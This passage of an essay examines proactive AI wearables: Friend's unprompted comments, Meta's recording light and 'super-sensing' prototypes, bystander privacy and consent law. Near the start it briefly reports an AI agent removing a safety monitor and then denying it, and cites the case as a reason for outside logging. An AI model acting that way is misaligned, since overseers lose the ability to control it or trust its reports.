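None of these principles specifically addresses interrupting someone through a wearable. They don't set an acceptable number of false alarms or specify how long to wait for a pause in conversation. They also apply only once the model is running, so they can't help when a small detector fails to wake it. Anthropic says its constitution is for its general-access models and doesn't fully fit some specialized ones.

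The maker of the glasses also keeps much of the authority. Under OpenAI's system, developers direct an application within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model within the developer's constraints, so a wearer who asks for fewer interruptions may get them only if the maker allows it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October revision, describes a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time spent using the product. That commitment concerns OpenAI's own intentions, and a company that builds glasses around the model could still profit from extra interruptions.

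OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes. It wants them to answer accurately when users ask how they used context, and KIberblick suggests asking a model why it personalized an answer. Asking is worth trying, but it can't replace a log. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Ordinary software outside the model's control should therefore record what an assistant hears and sends, and enforce the wearer's limits on both.

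## Pendants and glasses that record all day

Malkin and colleagues propose an assistant that listens only during periods its user chooses. The Friend pendant listens all the time, and its software controls when it comments. Meta has tested glasses that would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds. The argument for these devices is that people can't know in the morning which object or remark will matter by the evening, so a device that records only with permission will miss it.

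### Friend's unrequested comments

Friend is a plastic disc just under two inches across, worn on a cord around the neck. It has one microphone and works with an iPhone app. Software built on Google's Gemini models sends the wearer texts and notifications about what the microphone picks up, according to The Gadgeteer's *Friend AI Pendant Gets a Voice, and the Price Jumps to $249* (2026). The wearer can also tap the disc and talk to it.

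Descriptions of how Friend decides when to comment are vague. iClarified's *Friend Wants to Be Your AI Companion* (2024) describes the pendant as having its own "free will" to text when it chooses. Presumably a language model reads the latest speech and writes a comment if something seems worth mentioning.

In *I tried the viral AI 'Friend' necklace everyone's talking about*, Eva Roytburg (2025) describes wearing a Friend pendant for two weeks. It sent a worried message when she was quiet and another when she was somewhere noisy. A trigger that fires in both silence and noise is almost useless for judging whether she wants company. The pendant also couldn't distinguish background chatter from speech addressed to her. During a meeting with her manager, it texted, "Whoa, your manager approves me? That's quite the endorsement."

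Avi Schiffmann, Friend's founder, had told Roytburg that a wearer would value the pendant most during a breakup, because it would have heard everything. She was wearing it when her relationship ended in a tense call. It sent three messages asking if she was all right, but when she asked for advice, it had picked up only "fragments" of the call. A breakup is a reasonable time to check on someone, but better timing would not have fixed the pendant's failure to pick up enough of the call to be useful.

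Some of the pendant's comments did suit the moment. It wished her luck as she hurried between meetings, and it correctly identified "that Irish guy" from an earlier conversation. Tom's Guide's *I wore Friend, the AI companion that listens all day* is more favorable and describes regular check-ins that sometimes showed surprising emotional depth. Two reviews are too few to show how often the comments are welcome, and reviewers tend to pick their most entertaining examples.

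Even with thousands of wearers, it would be hard to measure how often a companion's remarks are warranted. A remark is warranted only if the wearer wanted company, and nobody else can judge that from a recording. It is easier to judge a stove warning, which is warranted if the pan was in danger. The company could count replies, as Mishra and colleagues did with their chatbot coach, but it would have to exclude those asking the device to stop.

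The second version, released on July 30, 2026, costs $249, up from $129, and has a speaker. Reports differ on what the speaker does. Engadget's *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse* describes spoken answers to the wearer's questions, while The Gadgeteer describes a pendant that talks unprompted. The difference matters because Roytburg could laugh at the message about her manager when she read it on her phone. If the pendant had spoken it aloud in the meeting, it would have interrupted two people and revealed to the manager that something was listening.

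### What a Friend owner can change

Each new pendant gets a random voice and personality, and its owner can't change them or rename it. The Next Web's *Everyone hated Friend’s AI necklace, so it came back* reports that the company has promised never to release an update that erases what a companion has become. This protects owners who grow attached to theirs, but an owner who finds the personality grating apparently has to put up with it or buy another pendant.

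The company has changed the assistant's personality for everyone before. An early version called Wired reviewers' meetings boring. After complaints, Schiffmann made it milder, or "lobotomized" it, as he told Roytburg. Roytburg would have preferred the rude version, so, as with Clippy, one setting could not suit everyone.

Neither The Gadgeteer nor Engadget mentions a setting for how often the pendant comments, or a way to stop the comments while keeping the memory. When Roytburg had had enough, she put the pendant in her bag. That would muffle the microphone, but a mute button would work better.

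The pendant's memory of conversations lasts 30 days unless the owner pays about $10 a month to extend it. The company could still keep a conversation after the pendant stops using it, so the short default doesn't guarantee privacy. Schiffmann said that the first version of Friend kept no audio or transcripts and that users could edit or delete its memories, according to Xataka On's *Friend Is an AI Wearable That Listens to You 24/7*. He also told Roytburg that destroying the pendant destroys the data.

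The terms that Roytburg had to accept allow much more than these assurances suggest. The company can collect audio, video and voice data and use it to train AI. Schiffmann said he had no plans to train models on the data or sell it, and called the terms "a bit extreme" by design. But the terms would already permit the training if he changed his plans.

The subscription also gives the company a reason to encourage attachment, because an owner who has confided in the pendant for a month has more to lose when the memory expires. In Horvitz's rule, this benefit to the company is the maker's gain, M, which lowers the threshold for speaking. The reviews don't show that the company tunes the comments this way, but an owner would have trouble detecting it.

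The public mostly learned of Friend through its advertising. In 2025 the company spent over $1 million on about 11,000 posters in the New York subway, and riders covered many of them with messages such as "Get real friends." Schiffmann said he had left white space on the posters to invite this. The graffiti shows that many people dislike the idea of an artificial friend, but it isn't evidence about how well the pendant times its comments. The company had sold around 3,000 pendants by that fall, so few of the people writing on the posters can have worn one.

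### Summaries instead of comments

A device can record all day and still interrupt very little. Bee, a small wearable whose maker Amazon acquired in 2025, turns the day's speech into summaries and suggested reminders for the wearer to read on a phone.

Suppose such a device finds 20 possible reminders in a day's conversation, 12 of them useful. If it spoke each one as it came up, the wearer would hear 8 false alarms, some in the middle of a conversation. An evening list would let the wearer skip those 8 in a few seconds, but if 3 of the useful reminders were about that afternoon, the list would come too late for them. Bounded deferral, with a separate deadline for each reminder, would handle this.

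Perception errors also go unnoticed in a list until someone reads it. If the software can't separate the wearer's conversations from the next table's, as Roytburg's pendant couldn't, a stranger's dental appointment could end up among the wearer's reminders. That mistake is easy to spot, but a wrong date for the wearer's own appointment is harder to notice, and the wearer can't check it without the original audio. Deleting recordings soon after transcription protects the people in them but makes the notes harder to correct.

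Limitless, whose pendant also recorded and summarized conversations, told customers that they could delete or download their data at any time and have audio deleted automatically after a set period. It offers less to people who talk to someone wearing the pendant. In its notice to them, Limitless says that it may use what it collects to train AI, that retention depends mainly on the wearer's choices, and that people with concerns should contact the person who recorded them.

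That accurately describes who has control, but it puts a heavy burden on a bystander, who would have to notice the pendant, find out what it was, and persuade an acquaintance to delete part of their personal record. The maker may also be sold, and a bystander who was comfortable with a small start-up has no say in the sale. Meta bought Limitless in December 2025 and wound down sales of the pendant, according to Sacra's *Built-In AI Beats Dedicated Pendant*.

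### Meta's glasses and the "super-sensing" prototypes

The Ray-Ban Meta glasses that people can buy take a photo or video only when the wearer presses a button or gives a voice command, so they do not record all day. Other Meta models have an action button that opens Meta AI, the company's assistant, unless the wearer assigns it to a favorite feature. The food log that Meta announced in 2026 also depends on the wearer. Meta says wearers record a meal with a voice prompt or a quick photo and ask when they want advice about what to eat next.

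In March 2026, Meta wrote that software updates would turn its assistant from a tool that needs a question each time into one that works more continuously, all day, according to IT之家's *Meta正研发“超级感知”智能眼镜，可连续录音并每隔几秒自动拍照* (2026), a Chinese news report. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that glasses would become a personal agent that stays with people all day and helps them remember things and reach their goals.

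MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026) summarizes a July 2026 Financial Times report that Meta was testing prototype glasses with features it calls "super sensing". The glasses record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that the wearer can later ask what they saw or heard. At one photo every five seconds, the glasses would take 11,520 photos in a sixteen-hour day, compared with about 64 for PAL, which took one every 15 minutes.

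In one proposal, neither Meta nor the wearer would get the raw recordings. Software would extract what the report calls metadata and upload it for Meta AI to search. Supporters inside the company argue that this has fewer implications for privacy, and it would keep reviewers from watching someone undress. But useful metadata would have to include notes such as "keys on the hall table, 8:10", and the same process would produce notes such as "Anna came to lunch and cried". As with PAL, a few words like these can reveal as much as the picture. The wearer also could not check the original recording to see whether Anna had cried or her eyes had watered from chopping onions.

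Meta was also discussing whether to train its AI on the data, and a software update might bring the features to glasses already on sale. These plans could change, and Meta's spokesperson declined to comment on internal prototypes. Such an update would be awkward for wearers and bystanders, because glasses that people expected to record only on command would start recording all day without looking any different.

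### What continuous recording is good for

TechRadar's *Meta's super-sensing AI glasses are still in the works* gives four examples of what all-day glasses could do: tell the wearer whether there is milk in the fridge, remind them to take their keys, tell them what a friend wanted for a birthday, and supply the name of someone they have met before. All four would be useful, and three clearly depend on something the glasses captured before anyone asked. Someone who turned recording on only for important moments would miss everyday details such as what was in the fridge.

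But the four examples need very different recordings. A small detector on the glasses could record where the keys last appeared and discard the rest of the picture. One photo each time the fridge opens would be enough to track the milk. Neither needs to capture another person. The birthday present requires a record of what a friend said, and the forgotten name requires recognizing somebody's face or voice. A maker that offered the four as separate functions could give wearers the first two with almost none of the intrusion of the others, while a single "super-sensing" switch would make wearers accept all four or none.

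Besides recordings, a proactive assistant needs to judge when to speak and what to bring up. In the EgoServe test, even an assistant with a searchable memory was poor at reminding people of earlier information. Searching on request is easier because the wearer chooses the time and topic by asking. The reported prototypes are mainly meant to answer such questions, so continuous recording may improve answers before it leads to well-timed reminders.

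### What the recording light tells a bystander

Meta's glasses have a small light that comes on when the wearer takes a photo or records. Meta says that if something covers the light, the glasses prompt the wearer to clear it before recording.

Some owners paid to have the light disabled. In July 2026 Meta announced an update for its second-generation glasses that shuts off the camera if the glasses detect that someone has tampered with or destroyed the light. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company was also removing Facebook Marketplace listings that offered to disable the light, and threatened to ban the sellers' accounts or sue them. *Meta Releases New 'Audio-Only' Glasses To Combat Privacy Concerns* (Kashif, 2026) describes further updates to older models in September.

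These measures help ensure that the light works, but bystanders still have to see it and know what it means. *AI wearables want to remember everything*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quotes the center's lawyer Sara Geoghegan, who points out that the light is small and that not everyone knows it signals recording. It can also be hard to see in daylight. A shutter sound would be harder to miss, but Meta argues that making one loud enough for people nearby to hear would not be practical.

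The light also stays off when Meta AI analyzes the wearer's surroundings without saving a photo or video. In a 2025 policy document, Meta argued that people would get used to a light that blinked for long periods and become less alert to actual filming. The executives working on super sensing reportedly want the light to stay off during super sensing too. Tom's Guide's *I praised Meta’s smart glasses privacy update yesterday* withdraws that praise because of the super-sensing report.

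Meta's argument has some merit, since people do stop noticing constant signals. But keeping the light off has a cost that the argument leaves out. Suppose all-day sensing became common, and of every 100 pairs of glasses a person walked past, 5 were filming, 35 were sensing for the AI and 60 were doing neither:

| | Light only for filming | Light for filming and sensing |
|---|---|---|
| **If the light is on** | Certainly filming | Filming in 5 of 40 cases (13%), sensing in the rest |
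| **If the light is off** | Sensing in 35 of 95 cases (37%) | Neither filming nor sensing |

Under Meta's rule, bystanders can learn something from a lit light but not from a dark one. Under the alternative, a dark light guarantees that the device isn't recording or analyzing them. People who mainly fear appearing in a video would prefer Meta's rule, while those who object to any analysis would prefer the alternative. Two different signals could serve both groups, if people could tell them apart on the corner of a glasses frame.

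Bystanders may not recognize a Friend pendant. They would probably take it for a key fob or a thick AirTag, according to Tom's Guide. The subway posters made it easier to recognize, and strangers stopped Roytburg three times to ask about hers.

Leaving out the camera avoids the problem for pictures. Meta launched audio-only glasses on September 23, 2026, alongside a third generation of its Ray-Ban models (Schoon, 2026, *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs*). No update can make the audio-only glasses take pictures. They also lack every function that depends on sight, so they could not detect an unattended pan, though they might pick up the smoke alarm. Bystanders still have to recognize the model to know it has no camera, and leaving out the camera doesn't help anyone who worries mainly about the microphone.

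### Defaults, controls and deletion

| | Friend 2.0 | Ray-Ban Meta glasses | Super-sensing prototypes, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On by default** | Microphone, continuously | Camera records only on command | Continuous sound and a photo every few seconds |
| **Help without a request** | Yes | Mostly answers requests | Mainly answers questions about the day |
| **What the wearer can adjust** | Length of memory, for a fee, but not voice or personality | Camera settings, in the phone app | Not announced |
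| **Sign for bystanders** | The pendant itself, if they recognize it | A light for photos and video, but not for AI analysis | Possibly none |
| **Where data go** | An AI service built on Google's models | To Meta when the wearer shares them with Meta AI | Extracted descriptions go to Meta's servers |
| **Past recordings** | Memory lasts 30 days by default; founder says wearers can delete memories | Photos and videos sync to the phone app for the wearer to manage | Raw recordings not kept; rules for the descriptions not announced |

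The Ray-Ban glasses leave the wearer the least to pause, because the camera is off until the wearer starts it. They also give the least help without a request, since a device can't volunteer help unless at least one detector is running before the wearer asks. But as the examples of the keys and the milk show, a device can do this without uploading a description of everything.

A pause control matters far more on devices that record continuously. Someone who walks into a changing room or starts talking about a friend's illness needs to stop the recording within a second or two, without opening an app. Wearers often remember too late, so a button that also erased the last few minutes would help.

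### Reviewers in Kenya and bans in pubs

Photos taken with Meta's glasses stay private unless the wearer shares them. If the wearer shares them with Meta AI, contractors may review them to improve the product, after filtering meant to remove identifying details. In February 2026, contract reviewers in Kenya told journalists they had to watch explicit footage, including people having sex and using the toilet. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a lawsuit against Meta makes similar allegations and includes the claim that "no reasonable consumer would ever expect a stranger to watch".

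The wearers may have agreed to the review in the terms, at least formally, but the other people in the footage had not, and the wearer's settings gave them no way to object. Mark McCreary, a privacy lawyer quoted in the same article, considers Meta's tamper protection a positive step but is more worried about the company's business, which earns over 90% of its revenue from advertising and so profits from knowing more about people.

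Meta's record on face recognition adds to the distrust. Reports in 2026 revealed that its glasses platform contained inactive face-recognition software, which the company then removed. Face recognition could turn a photo of a stranger into a record of where a named person was.

When bystanders can't individually refuse to be recorded, a venue can sometimes refuse for them. Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) reports that several British venues, including the pub chain Wetherspoon, have restricted the use of smart glasses. A ban protects customers without depending on the wearer's goodwill, which no setting on the glasses does. Bans are harder to enforce when the glasses look ordinary, and they burden people who need the glasses to see. Meta sells its glasses with prescription lenses, so a customer asked to take them off may not be able to read the menu. Camera-free glasses would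 help that customer if staff could tell that they had no camera.

Schoon reports that smart glasses are still growing quickly in popularity despite the backlash, with Meta by far the largest seller. Perhaps buyers are less worried than critics. Sales growth is also unsurprising when the buyer gets the benefit and much of the harm falls on other people.

### Consent and data-protection law

Under the US federal wiretap statute, a private person may record a conversation if they take part in it or if one participant has agreed in advance, unless they do it to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Some states are stricter. California's Penal Code requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. A conversation does not count as confidential if its participants could reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it.

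A wearer might have lunch with a friend while a couple talk at the next table. Federal law lets the wearer record the conversation with the friend without asking. That permission doesn't cover the couple's conversation, because the wearer isn't part of it, though the couple may have no reasonable expectation of privacy in a crowded café. If the wearer and the friend move to a living room in California, recording the friend without consent could be illegal. A pendant with one permanent mode can't adjust to these differences, so the wearer has to keep track of them. MacRumors says it is unclear whether the company or the wearer would be liable for violations.

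One technical fix is to recognize the wearer's voice and keep only their words. Illinois's biometric privacy law requires a company to get a written release before collecting someone's voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. The wearer can sign a release during setup, but the people they meet have not signed one, which is a serious obstacle to any feature that names acquaintances by voice or face.

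The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places more of the burden on companies. By default, a company may process only the personal data that each specific purpose requires. This limit applies to how much data it collects, how long it keeps them and who can see them. A maker would have trouble arguing that it needs a transcript of a user's lunch conversation to remind them about their keys. The regulation also requires purposes to be specific, whereas a vague one such as "companionship" would seem to justify recording almost anything.

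Health data get extra protection, and a company generally can't process them without explicit consent or another listed exception. A watch that looks for signs of hypertension plainly collects health data, but a microphone can too. If a friend mentions a diagnosis over dinner, the wearer's consent does not count as the friend's.

The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, which may cover a wearer who keeps a private diary of the day. The exemption does not cover companies that provide the means of processing the data. Schiffmann told Roytburg that he was avoiding the regulatory burden by not selling Friend in Europe.
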